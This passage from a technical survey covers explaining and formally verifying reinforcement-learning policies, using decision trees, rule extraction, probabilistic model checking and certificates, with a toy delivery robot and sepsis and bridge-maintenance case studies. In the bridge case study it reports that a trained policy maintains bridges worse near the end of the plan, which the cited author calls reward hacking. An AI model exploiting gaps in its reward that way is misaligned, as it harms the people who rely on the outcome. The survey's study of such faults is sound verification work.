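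A template with a single test cannot reproduce the robot's trained policy. The robot charges in 100 but drives in 110 and 000, so the test would have to separate 100 from both other states. A test of b sends 100 and 110 to the same leaf, and a test of p or d sends 100 and 000 to the same leaf. The solver therefore finds no solution, and it can report an unsatisfiable core, which is a small set of constraints that already conflict. Here, the constraints for these three states are enough to produce a conflict.

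Checking every tree separately would take far too long, so dtPaynt works with whole families of trees:

1. For a given family, it builds a reduced MDP in which an action is available in a state only if some tree in the family chooses it there.
2. It computes the optimal policy for this MDP. This policy may combine choices from different trees, so no tree in the family can have a higher value.
3. If that value is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the entire family.
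4. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the policy fits a tree in the family. If it does, this is the family's best tree, and dtPaynt records it.
5. If it does not, dtPaynt splits the family in two and repeats the procedure on each part.

dtPaynt uses the unsatisfiable core to help choose where to split the family. The solver looks for two trees that differ in one entry, such that at least one of them gives the policy's action in each conflicting state. If the policy in step 4 were the robot's trained one, both trees could test b and drive on a full battery, but on a low battery one would charge and the other would drive. The first would match the policy in 100, the second in 110, and both in 000. dtPaynt would then split the family on the action for a low battery. It also evaluates both trees, one of which is "charge exactly when b".

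If the search finishes, it is guaranteed to find the best tree for the template, but the problem is NP-hard. In most experiments, dtPaynt reached its 20-minute limit before the search finished, so it had not proved that its trees were the best possible.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPaynt with OMDT, which encodes the whole search as one mixed-integer program. The two did about equally well on 10 smaller problems, but OMDT did not beat dtPaynt on any of 11 larger ones. They also compared dtPaynt with dtControl, which quickly turns a given optimal policy into a tree that represents it exactly. The table shows results for some of the largest problems, scaled so that 1 is optimal and 0 is the value of choosing actions at random.

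| Problem | States | Tests in dtControl's exact tree | Tests in dtPaynt's tree | Value of dtPaynt's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij-20 | 1 million | 393,000 | 0 | 1 |
| pnueli-zuck-5 | 308,000 | 1,258 | 0 | 1 |
| firewire-f-36 | 212,000 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| pacman-30 | 853,000 | 144 | 6 | 0.76 |
| csma, large version | 1.5 million | 236 | 22 | 0.99 |
| consensus, large version | 23,000 | 841 | 452 | 0.99 |

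On the last two problems, dtPaynt found no good small tree by itself, so it started from dtControl's tree and replaced its parts one by one with smaller ones. On a smaller version of consensus, it did find a tree with ten tests and a value of 0.93. dtControl's tree had about 38 times as many tests.

The trees with no tests consist of a single action. Wherever that action is unavailable, the policy picks one of the available actions at random. This rule keeps trees small, since they don't have to encode which actions are available, but the tree then doesn't show everything the policy does. The consensus tree, with 452 tests, is too large for anyone to take in at once.

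### Diagrams that test numbers and share their parts

Exact rewriting can't change the policy, but it can use a more compact notation. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* combines the advantages of trees and OBDDs in a diagram that tests predicates like a tree and shares its parts like an OBDD. An OBDD tests one bit at a time. If the robot's battery level ranged from 0 to 100, the level would take seven bits, and testing whether it is at most 19 would take five decision nodes. A tree can do this with the single predicate "battery ≤ 19", but it has to repeat a group of tests in every branch that uses it, while an OBDD stores the group only once.

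To build one, dtControl first learns a tree that represents the policy exactly. Each predicate in the tree then becomes a Boolean variable of an ordinary OBDD, and standard software merges identical parts and looks for a good variable order. Two further steps make the diagram smaller:

- The OBDD software doesn't know that the predicates are related, so it may test "battery > 20" on a branch where "battery > 50" is already true. A solver recognises that the answer "no" is impossible there, and the test can go.
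- The diagram may choose any action in states missing from the original policy table, if this allows more merging. Its agreement with the policy is therefore guaranteed only for the states in the table.

Andriushchenko and colleagues mention a more drastic idea from 2015 that keeps only the decisions in states the policy is likely to visit, but loses some precision.

The table gives the number of decision nodes for five of the 25 policies tested.

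| Policy | States | OBDD on bits | Tree | Predicate decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
| traffic_30m | 16.6 million | 4,522 | 6,286 | 2,350 |
| pacman.5 | 232 | 440 | 21 | 21 |
| exploding-blocksworld.5 | 76,741 | 39,436 | 2,490 | 3,635 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 72,192 |

Predicates account for most of the improvement over OBDDs. On average, the new diagrams are 77% smaller than OBDDs, but the trees are already 73% smaller. The benefit of sharing varies much more between policies. The diagrams are smaller than the trees for eight policies, the same size for eight and larger for nine. On average, they are 16% smaller than the trees, but this falls to about 4% without 10rooms, where more than half of the diagram's nodes have several branches leading to them.

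### How little an agreement rate guarantees

A surrogate can agree with the original policy most of the time and still fail badly. Suppose the robot runs the safe policy, "charge exactly when b", and someone fits the surrogate "charge when the battery is low and there is no parcel". In the long run, the safe robot spends a sixth of its time in each of six states. The two policies differ in only one of them, 110, so the surrogate agrees with 83% of the robot's decisions. But a robot controlled by the surrogate would be certain to get stranded eventually.

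The agreement rate doesn't show which policy is better. The rule "charge exactly when b" agrees with 17 of the 21 decisions that the trained policy makes on average, or 81%, and its choices are better where the two disagree.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, gives a bound on the reward that a surrogate can lose. Let J be a policy's expected discounted reward, γ the discount factor, R the largest absolute reward in one step, and ε the share of disagreements among the states that the original visits, with later visits counting for less. Then

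J(original) − J(surrogate) ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)².

The total future reward always lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so one different action can lower it by at most 2R/(1 − γ). The other factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps at which the policies' actions can differ. A similar bound already existed for VIPER, a method that fits decision trees to networks.

The bound assumes that rewards are limited and that the original policy is deterministic. If the network samples its actions, the bound applies only to the version that always takes the most probable action, which may perform much better or worse than the network itself. ε must also reflect the states that the original policy visits, so an agreement rate measured on a different distribution of states can't be used.

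For long tasks, the bound is usually useless. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.99, as in one of Garrido-Merchán's tests, it guarantees a loss below 1 only if the policies disagree in fewer than one in 19,800 visits. A tighter version replaces the largest possible loss from each disagreement with the actual loss. This is the difference in return between following the original policy for one action and then the surrogate, and following the surrogate throughout.

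Suppose the robot earns 1 for every decision it makes before getting stranded, with γ = 0.9. Starting at the dock with a full battery and no parcel, the safe policy earns 10 and the surrogate earns 7.04, a loss of 2.96. Here ε is 0.167, so the general bound allows a loss of about 33, more than three times the most the robot could earn. In state 110, charging once and then following the surrogate earns 1.77 more than driving. The sharper bound is therefore 0.167 × 1.77 / 0.1 = 2.96, which equals the actual loss.

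Calculating the sharper bound requires a complete model of the environment and the surrogate's exact value in every state. With those, one can calculate both policies' rewards directly and compare them. The bound is therefore more useful for finding which disagreements reduce the reward than for proving that a surrogate is good.

### Turning a network into a Prolog program

Garrido-Merchán's method produces an ordered list of rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It first records the action the network selects in every reachable state. It then adds rules one at a time, choosing each rule's conditions so that the rule covers many states and usually gives the network's action. The program uses the first rule that applies. An optional final stage adds, removes or reorders rules, and keeps a change only if the program's exact reward increases.

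A rule in an ordered list is not a reason in the sense of a prime implicant, because it applies only if all the earlier rules have failed. The robot's trained policy could be written as follows:

1. If the robot has a parcel and is at the dock, charge.
2. If it has a parcel, drive.
3. If its battery is low, charge.
4. Otherwise, drive.

The third rule is false when read alone, because the robot drives in 110. A reader has to remember that the rule applies only to robots without a parcel, and longer lists have more of these hidden conditions.

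The first test was KeyDoor, a small grid world with 16,944 reachable states, in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. For 15 fully trained networks, lists of six rules achieved the optimal reward, which was more than the networks earned. For 15 networks whose training had stopped early, the lists were often worse than the networks. After at most two edits each, 14 of these lists were optimal and the other was very close. But the edits also made the lists slightly less accurate descriptions of the networks, raising the typical disagreement with the network's preferred actions from 29% to 32%.

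The second test, DoorKey, is a similar task on grids of different sizes. Garrido-Merchán fitted the surrogates to networks trained on an 8×8 grid and ran them on two other sizes without retraining. CART is a standard algorithm for learning decision trees.

| Policy | Typical size | Reward on 6×6 | Reward on 8×8 | Reward on 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 12,038 parameters | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
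| Prolog rules with relations | 9 rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree with the same relations | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| CART tree with coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |

The relations explain the difference, since a tree that uses them does as well as the Prolog program. One of them, written by hand, searches the grid for a shortest path to the key, the door or the goal and returns the next move. With it, "go to the key" takes one rule. The rule summarises the behaviour well, but it doesn't show how the network finds its way, and most of the computation is in code that the reader of the rules doesn't see. Short lists can also contain redundant rules. In one published list, the agent opens the door under one rule if it is facing the door and has the key, and under the next rule whether or not it has the key, so the first rule is unnecessary.

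Continuous inputs such as speeds and angles have no such relations, so the rules have to compare each input with fixed thresholds. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently, finer thresholds made the rules agree better with the network on held-out states, but the spacecraft kept crashing. The rules scored between −467 and −240, compared with 221 for the network. Small errors took the spacecraft into states that the network never visited, so the rules had not been trained on them.

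The remedy is to let the surrogate control the spacecraft, record the network's action in every state it reaches, and fit the rules again. This method, DAgger, raised the reward to 155 with the finest thresholds. Part of the remaining gap arises because rules with thresholds divide the input space into boxes, which can only approximate a slanted boundary between two actions with steps. With d inputs and B intervals per input, the number of boxes that such a boundary crosses grows as B^(d−1). For LunarLander's eight inputs and 12 intervals, this is on the order of 36 million.

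### Training a policy that is nearly logical

*Neural DNF-MT* gives the network a logical structure before training starts. Its inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and its units act as approximate "and" and "or" gates. For example, 6p + 6d − 6 is positive only if p and d are both true, while 6p + 6d + 6 is positive if at least one is. The constant terms start small in magnitude and grow during training, because the network may otherwise fail to learn anything. After training, a program removes unnecessary connections and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit becomes a logical rule.

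Rounding can change the policy. In one trained network, three conditions contributed to an action with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the condition with the smallest weight was true, and the action was correctly off. Rounding set all three weights to 6, so one true condition was enough to switch the action on. The rules then prescribed two actions at once.

Such changes can be rare but serious. In Taxi, the processed networks could not finish within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states. In Blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% for the networks to 40.8% for the extracted rules.

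The method worked better in a corridor with three doors. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced a network that solved the task, and 25 of these networks could be turned into rules that solved it in the fewest possible steps. One set had only three rules, whose conditions were predicates learned during training. A solver had to work out what these predicates meant in terms of the agent's view of the grid.

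These policies are also easy to edit. When the task changed so that the agent had to stop in front of the goal and press a button, the researchers edited the rules by hand and converted them back into a network. The new network solved the task without further training.

### Describing what the policy achieves

A tree or rule list shows which action the policy takes in each state, but not what those actions accomplish. *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2023) describes a policy with a temporal-logic formula of the form "eventually F, and always G", where F is the task and G is a condition the agent maintains throughout. For "charge exactly when b", a suitable formula would be "eventually the robot delivers a parcel, and it is never stranded", and the trained policy violates the second part.

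Yuasa and colleagues train a new policy for each candidate formula and compare its action probabilities with those of the original policy in sampled states. States in which the original strongly prefers one action count for more. Counting how many of the original policy's runs satisfy a formula would be simpler, but it would favour formulas so loose that almost any run satisfies them. The search tries formulas that differ from the current one in a single respect, such as whether a predicate is negated or whether it belongs to F or G, and moves to the best of them if its policy matches the original more closely. If none does, the search widens for a few steps and then stops.

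One test was a game of capture the flag with four predicates, each stating that two things are close together, such as the agent and the enemy flag. These allowed 640 formulas. The agent whose policy was to be explained had been trained to eventually reach the enemy flag without letting its opponent reach the agent's flag, and to always either avoid the opponent or stay in its own territory.

The result depends heavily on the predicates, because a formula can only include goals that the predicates can express. The search may also miss the best formula. A close match between action probabilities doesn't prove that the original policy satisfies the formula, but model checking can test this separately.

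### Whether people understand the result

Researchers usually measure a policy's readability indirectly, by its size. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* appeals to Occam's razor and to programmers' experience that duplicated code makes software harder to understand. Garrido-Merchán treats interpretability as a stand-in for aims such as auditing, not as something to measure. These are reasonable arguments for smaller policies, but they don't show that people understand them. Saulières's survey found that tests on people are uncommon in the wider field too.

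The number of nodes can also be a misleading measure of how easy a policy is to read. In a tree, only one path leads to each node, so a reader at that node knows the results of all the earlier tests. In a diagram, several paths may lead to the same node. This reduces the number of nodes, but the reader can't tell from the node alone how the earlier tests turned out.

A more direct test would be to have people predict the policy's action in states they had not seen, or find a dangerous decision. The study would have to use the policy that controls the agent, because someone who had learned the robot's one-test tree could predict every action of that tree and still wrongly expect the trained robot to charge in state 110.

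## Verifying what the policy does in its environment

The explanation for driving in state 110 showed that the robot ignores its low battery there. The harm this does depends on how often the robot enters state 110, which no analysis of a single decision can show. Probabilistic model checking computes this frequency from the policy and the MDP.

### Building and solving the Markov chain

The procedure has five steps:

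1. Write the environment as an MDP, usually in a modelling language such as PRISM. Each command in PRISM gives a condition on the state, an action, and the possible results with their probabilities.
2. Run the policy on the initial state to get its action.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability, and run the policy on each new state in turn. When no new states appear, the reachable part of the induced Markov chain is complete.
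4. State the property in PCTL.
5. Solve a system of linear equations for its probability.

The policy only has to be run, not encoded, so the network can be any size. The number of states determines how much computation verification takes.

PCTL describes runs with a few operators. "F stranded" means that the robot gets stranded at some point, "F≤4 stranded" means that this happens within four steps, and "φ U ψ" means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true. The formula P<0.01(F≤10 stranded) means that the probability of getting stranded within ten steps is below 1%. Replacing P<0.01 with P=? turns the formula into a query for that probability.

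From the robot's usual start, 001, step 3 gives the same five states as before, 001, 010, 110, 000 and 100, plus "stranded". For a property with a time limit, it is enough to carry the probabilities forward one step at a time. After one step, the robot is in 010 or 110 with probability 1/2 each. After two steps, it is stranded with probability 1/8, in 000 with probability 1/4 and in 100 with probability 5/8. The third step cannot strand it but leaves it in 110 with probability 1/8, so the fourth step adds 1/32 to the probability that it is stranded. The probability that the robot is stranded within four steps is therefore 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32.

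Without a time limit, let x(s) be the probability of eventually getting stranded from state s. The chain gives these equations:

x(001) = x(000) = 1/2·x(010) + 1/2·x(110)

x(010) = 1/2·x(000) + 1/2·x(100)

x(110) = 1/4 + 3/4·x(100)

x(100) = x(001)

The values for 001, 000 and 100 are therefore equal, and by the second line 010 has the same value. If we call this value x, the first line becomes x = 7/8·x + 1/8, so x = 1. This means the trained robot is certain to get stranded eventually.

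The equations alone can have more than one solution. In state 011 the robot charges forever, so the equation is x(011) = x(011), which any number satisfies. Model checkers therefore first find the states that cannot reach the target and set their values to 0.

The table compares the trained policy with a version that differs only by charging in state 110, and with the policy "charge exactly when b". The last row needs one more bit in the state to record whether the robot has delivered anything yet.

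| Probability, starting from 001 | Trained policy | Trained policy, but charging in 110 | Charge exactly when b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded within 2 steps | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Stranded within 4 steps | 5/32 | 0 | 0 |
| Stranded within 10 steps | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Stranded eventually | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stranded before it ever charges (drive U stranded) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers at least one parcel | 7/8 | 1/2 | 1 |

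The one-action repair passes the checks in the first five rows, but it sends the robot to 011, where it charges endlessly. Half the time, this happens before the robot's first delivery.

If the deployed policy chooses its actions at random, the chain has to include every action it might take, and each transition probability becomes an average weighted by the probabilities of the actions. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker compared this method with the shortcut of including only the most probable action in each state. In Crazy Climber, a game about dodging falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 when the true value was 1. The property has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad action at each step can make an eventual collision certain. In the two other games they tested, the shortcut gave the right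 answers. The full check of Crazy Climber took 1,313 seconds, compared with 146 for the shortcut, because its chain had five times as many states.

Solving the equations takes time polynomial in the number of states. For a succinct MDP, even deciding whether a policy's probability of success within a limited number of steps reaches a threshold is PP-complete.

### Queries about reasons

PCTL formulas refer to states through labels, and a label can record anything that someone has computed about a state, including an explanation. For the robot, we can label a state "ignores battery" if no prime implicant explanation of the action there contains b. Among the five reachable states, only 110 gets this label. The robot reaches it within one step with probability 1/2 and eventually with probability 1. The probability of

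¬(ignores battery) U stranded

is 0, so the robot never gets stranded without first making a decision that ignores the battery. The explanation identified a gap in the policy, and the query shows that this gap is behind every failure.

The other way to combine the two is to change the policy, rebuild the chain and check the property again. One can remove an input, make it coarser, feed the policy a false value, or replace one action with another, as in the middle column of the table above. The resulting change in the property's probability measures how much the input or action matters for the outcome.

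COOL-MC, a tool built on the model checker Storm, supports both approaches. Its labels come from importance scores, not from prime implicants.

### Sepsis treatment

In the sepsis study, Gross used an MDP that other researchers had derived from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Nearly all of its 717 states represent clusters of similar patient conditions. Its 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For each cluster, the policy receives 47 measurements, including the SOFA score, which rates organ failure. The PRISM file identifies states only by number, because writing out the measurements would take several gigabytes. COOL-MC adds labels while it builds the model, such as "high SOFA" for the top quarter of scores.

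Gross first checked the whole MDP, which gives limits that hold for every possible policy.

| Event | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Patient survives | 0.633 | 0.875 |
| Patient survives without ever having a high SOFA score | 0.299 | 0.467 |
| High SOFA score and high lactate at the same time | 0.205 | 0.415 |
| High SOFA score at some point | 0.443 | not given |
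| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.527 | not given |

In this model, the choice of treatment policy can change the probability of survival by up to 24 percentage points, and no policy can keep the risk of severe organ failure below 44%. Each limit comes from the policy that is best or worst for that one event, so one policy may not be able to reach several of these limits.

The trained policy achieves the optimal survival probability, 0.8751, but its training makes this less surprising. The network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed, then trained for 25,000 episodes with a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The check confirms that the training worked and shows how the policy treats patients: 21.6% survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, 54.1% at some point get the maximum dose of fluid without vasopressors,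 and 10.3% get the maximum of both. The induced chain had all 717 states, but only 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821.

The policy relies on past doses through one input, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Removing this input lowered the survival probability more than removing any other, and shuffling inputs showed that it was the most influential in 93.4% of states. A PCTL query gave a probability of 1 that a patient passes through such a state, but this adds little because almost every state qualifies. An "until" query for the probability that the input stays the most influential throughout treatment would be more informative.

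Gross suspects that the policy simply continues earlier dosing, but the evidence shows only that the policy relies on past doses, not why. The network may instead be using them as a convenient way to tell the clusters apart.

### Bridge maintenance

The bridge study is a better test of the method because its policy was not optimal. Three bridges each have a rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year, the policy chooses whether to do nothing, make a minor repair, make a major repair or replace each bridge, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units respectively. The budget is 10 units every four years, and the plan runs for 20 years.

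The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. To compute the probability of failure, Gross needed only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the whole check took 51 seconds. Besides its 3.55% probability of failure, the trained policy has an 11.9% probability of letting a bridge reach a critical rating (2 or lower) and a 36.2% probability of letting one become poor. Some policy achieves 0% for each of these.

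Several further checks changed what the policy could observe or do:

| Change | Probability that a bridge fails |
|---|---|
| None | 3.55% |
| The policy always receives a date in the last four years | 7.54% |
| The policy receives bridge 1's rating in only three levels | 3.54% |
| Every replacement becomes a major repair | 3.55% |

The second row shows that the policy maintains the bridges less well when it has information that the plan is about to end. Gross calls this reward hacking. The run ends after year 20 whether or not a bridge has failed, so the reward function does not penalize a failure in the final year. Such a failure would still matter to a bridge owner, and the average reward during training would not have revealed the problem.

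Gross also reports a bias towards bridge 1, measured by how strongly small changes in each input affect the network's output. When bridge 2 is in poor condition, bridge 1's rating still has more influence than bridge 2's. When bridge 3 is in poor condition, its rating ranks sixth out of seven inputs. This finding is less secure than the probabilities because it rests on gradients, a form of saliency. Coarsening bridge 1's rating made almost no difference to safety, so the network's sensitivity to that rating may matter little in practice. Coarsening bridge 3's rating in the same way would show whether the policy neglects that bridge.

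Gross takes the low probability that the budget ever reaches zero, about one in a million, as a sign of cautious spending. But the budget may instead last because the policy keeps choosing repairs it cannot afford. The policy's most common choice, made in a third of states, costs 4 units, and a budget of 10 covers that only twice in four years. When the policy chooses something it cannot afford, the simulator substitutes the first action on its list, which is to do nothing, so the budget may stop at 2 units. Likewise, Gross's finding that the policy never leaves all three bridges alone may describe its choices rather than what happens to the bridges. Adding a label for "chosen action is unaffordable" and running one more query would settle both points.

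### Certificates and small witnesses

Model checkers are large programs, and users have found bugs in them. Most also compute approximate answers. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the model checker Storm, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) relaxed the solver's precision from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, and the computed probability of winning a board game fell from 0.63 to 0.58. A certificate lets a much simpler program check the model checker's answer independently.

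Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, derive such certificates from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when linear inequalities have a solution. To certify that a chain reaches a target with at least a certain probability, one assigns a number z(s) to each state such that

z(s) ≤ (probability of moving from s straight to the target) + (average of z over the other next states, weighted by their probabilities).

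If this holds in every state, no z(s) is higher than the true probability. To show that the robot gets stranded with probability at least 1/8, we can set z(001) = 1/8, z(110) = 1/4 and all other values to 0. We can then check the condition with a few additions, without solving equations. The right side is 1/2·0 + 1/2·1/4 = 1/8 in 001, 1/4 + 3/4·0 = 1/4 in 110, and at least 0 in the other states.

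Reversing the inequality certifies an upper bound. In an MDP, requiring the inequality for every action certifies the bound for all policies at once. Certifying that some policy achieves a bound requires a number for each state-action pair, which can be read as the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state. All these certificates require that, under every policy, each state can reach either the target or a state from which the target can never be reached. Without this assumption, z(011) = 1 would pass the test and wrongly certify that a robot that charges forever gets stranded. A standard simplification removes such loops from the model beforehand.

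Certificates also show which part of the chain is responsible. A witnessing subsystem keeps only some of the states, treats every transition to the others as a miss, and still reaches the target with the required probability. Funke and colleagues prove that the states with non-zero values in a certificate form such a subsystem, and that a certificate with as many zeros as possible gives a smallest one. The certificate for 1/8 gives {001, 110}, which points directly to the drive on a low battery. Higher thresholds need more states:

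| Claim about the trained robot | Smallest witnessing subsystem |
|---|---|
| Stranded with probability at least 1/8 | 001, 110 |
| At least 1/5 | 001, 110, 100 |
| At least 1/3 | 001, 110, 100, 010 |
| Certain | all five reachable states |

Finding a smallest witness is NP-complete even for chains without cycles, though it takes polynomial time for tree-shaped chains. In Funke and colleagues' experiments on Markov chains, the exact method reached its 30-minute limit in almost every case. Their faster method solves a linear program, then solves it again with heavy penalties on the entries that were small the first time, which pushes many of them to zero. The result is a valid witness but may not be the smallest. The second round made the witnesses noticeably smaller, and further rounds helped little. On the models tested, at least one version of this method found smaller witnesses than an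 earlier tool, COMICS, which ran out of memory on one model with 15,875 states.

Real systems usually have several requirements, such as serving every request with probability above 0.9 while keeping the probability of failure below 0.01. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to such combinations and to properties of infinite runs, such as "the robot returns to the dock again and again". The certificate's size grows linearly with the size of the MDP but exponentially with the number of requirements. The paper's tool, built on Storm, stores probabilities as fractions and checks certificates in exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot affect the result.

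Once a policy is fixed, witnessing several requirements is no harder than witnessing one, because a part of the resulting Markov chain supports all of them together exactly when it supports each separately. This is not generally true of an MDP, where different requirements may need different policies.

### When there are too many states to list

Building the chain state by state fails when the policy can reach too many states, and is impossible when the inputs are continuous. Bounded checking avoids listing the states. Like the naive method for explaining sequences, it links k copies of the encoded network, and a solver searches for outcomes that lead to a bad state within k steps. For the robot, two steps are enough to find the path from 001 through 110 to "stranded". If the solver finds nothing, this proves only that the policy cannot reach a bad state within k steps. Any reachable state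 can be reached in fewer steps than there are states, so a large enough k would extend the proof to any number of steps, but with n variables this could require nearly 2ⁿ copies of the network.

The bounded check shows whether a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bacci and Parker added probabilities by grouping states into regions. They attach to the network a layer whose output is negative where the policy chooses a given action and positive elsewhere. If the bounds on this output are both negative over a region, the policy always chooses the action there. If both are positive, it never does. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the region and tries again, down to a set precision. The regions then serve as the states of a finite model.

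Their *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) handles policies that choose actions at random. For each region of states, a mixed-integer program computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action. These bounds define an interval MDP, whose transition probabilities are ranges. Merging states also produces ranges in the robot example. If we merge 010 and 110 into "has a parcel, away from the dock", a drive from this region strands the robot with a probability between 0 and 1/4. The probability of getting stranded within two steps then also lies between 0 and 1/4. This range is correct but wide, and splitting the region by battery level restores the exact value of 1/8.

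*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure for a neural network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The method divides the state space into cells and uses a network verifier to find all the advice the network could give within each cell. It then calculates the bound by assuming that the network always gives the worst of this advice. The bound covers every point in the cells, whereas plots of the network's advice show only the tested points.

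Gross and Spieker point out that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and units, whereas building the chain works for any network but only for a manageable number of discrete states. The bounds also loosen over time, because each step starts from a set of states that is already too large. Marzari and colleagues describe this as a general problem with passing sets of states through the network and the environment.

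Predicate abstraction can prove safety for runs of any length. It groups together all the states that agree on a few chosen yes-or-no statements about the state, called predicates. One group has a transition to another if the policy can move from at least one state in the first to at least one in the second, which a solver can check using the encoded network. These transitions cover everything the policy can do, and perhaps more, so if no path through the groups leads to a bad state, the policy is safe.

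To prove that the trained robot, starting from 001, never reaches 011, we begin with a single predicate, "the state is 011". The solver finds that 111, a state outside this group, leads into it. This suggests a path from the start to 011, but the path is spurious because 001 does not lead to 011 and the robot never reaches 111. We therefore add the predicate "there is a parcel at the dock". The solver now finds no way to get from a state without a parcel at the dock to a state with one, because a robot away from the dock with a parcel always drives, every drive ends away from the dock, and charging never produces a parcel. This completes the proof without listing the reachable states, and also establishes one of the rules that earlier shortened the robot's explanations.

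Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced this approach for neural policies. Calls to the solver take a lot of computation, so their algorithm first tries easier tests that can rule out a transition. On planning problems with unsafe states and uncertain outcomes, the algorithm handled more cases than listing the states or checking a bounded number of steps. But a person had to supply the predicates, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) calls the method's most important limitation. The review adds that the method needs full access to the network and a formal model of the environment, and that most of its speed-ups work only for ReLU networks.

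*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) removed the need for handmade predicates. When its tool finds a spurious path, it uses the path to derive new predicates and tries again, much as we did for the robot. In the paper's experiments, no other approach proved any policy safe, including an encoding for nuXmv, a leading model checker. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addressed how to choose predicates that suit the particular policy. These proofs ignore how likely each outcome is, so they can show that a failure is impossible but not that it is rare.

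### The model and the world

Every result so far is a theorem about an MDP, and it is guaranteed to hold for the real robot only if the MDP models that robot accurately. Suppose a full battery fails on one trip in 1,000, but the MDP leaves this out. A correct proof would then show that the policy "charge exactly when b" has probability 0 of ever stranding the robot, although the real robot is certain to get stranded eventually.

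The models in the case studies differ from the real settings they represent. The sepsis model replaces patients with clusters and reflects hospital practice from 2001 to 2012, and its designers warn against drawing medical conclusions from it. The bridge model uses artificial deterioration rates and gives the policy each bridge's true condition, whereas real inspectors can differ by several points when rating the same component.

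One reply is to make the model conservative, so that it allows at least everything that could happen. If people may load parcels at the dock, the model can treat loading as a move an opponent can make at any time. The policy "Charge exactly when b" still never strands the robot, because the robot never drives on a low battery, whoever loads the parcels. The proof that the trained robot never reaches 011 rightly fails, because a person could now put it in that state. However, a sufficiently cautious model makes every policy look unsafe.

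A less drastic way to handle uncertain probabilities is to replace them with intervals. In the board game from the Storm tutorial, players pick fruit before a raven arrives, and each result of a die has probability 1/6. When Volk and colleagues let each probability vary between 5/36 and 7/36, the best achievable probability of winning changed from 0.63 to a range of 0.43 to 0.80. Errors of up to 1/36 in the die probabilities had a larger effect than the player's choice of strategy. For the trained robot, suppose that a full battery runs low with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and that a drive on a low battery strands the robot with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. The robot's risk of being stranded within two steps is then between 0.08 and 0.18 instead of exactly 1/8.

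The robot eventually gets stranded with probability 1 under the trained policy and probability 0 under "charge exactly when b". These results hold whatever the exact transition probabilities are, as long as the model has the right list of possible transitions, but a single missing transition can completely overturn them. Properties with a time limit are less fragile. With the 1-in-1,000 battery fault, the safe robot's risk within 100 steps is still below 10%, because it makes at most 100 trips. A verified bound on the risk over a realistic period is therefore often more trustworthy than a verified claim that the robot will never get stranded.

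Checks at run time can catch some of what the model omits. A shield still needs a model to determine which actions to override, and according to Marzari and colleagues, shields have worked mainly in small, discrete problems. For continuous systems, engineers use barrier functions, which define a safe set of states and exclude any action that would take the system outside it. When a network learns the barrier function from data, someone has to verify that network too, so Marzari and colleagues conclude that this approach shifts the work of verification rather than removing it. A simpler monitor could compare each observed transition with the model and raise an alarm at the first one the model rules out. It would detect the battery fault, but only after the fault had stranded a robot.

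Gross offers a different defence, that a rough model is good enough for finding faults. The bridge policy's neglect of maintenance near the end of the plan is a property of the network and may well appear in other environments. An engineer can investigate such a fault without trusting the model's numbers, but can rely on a proof of safety only if the model leaves out nothing important.

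## Optimal policies that have no small representation

Some environments have a short description but, unless a widely held conjecture is false, no optimal policy of reasonable size. This matters for verification because a policy must be written down before it can be verified. In the examples so far, this was always possible. The delivery robot's policy, "charge exactly when the battery is low", takes a single test.

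Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, proves that if every succinct MDP had an optimal policy whose circuit was at most polynomially larger than the MDP, NP would lie in P/poly and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The result is for short horizons, where only the first T steps matter and T is included in the size of the problem.

A proof that some optimal policies have no small representation has to address the size of the representation. Showing that these policies are hard to find isn't enough, because a hard problem can have a short solution. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, yet the answer for each program is a single bit.

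### A bet on a random formula

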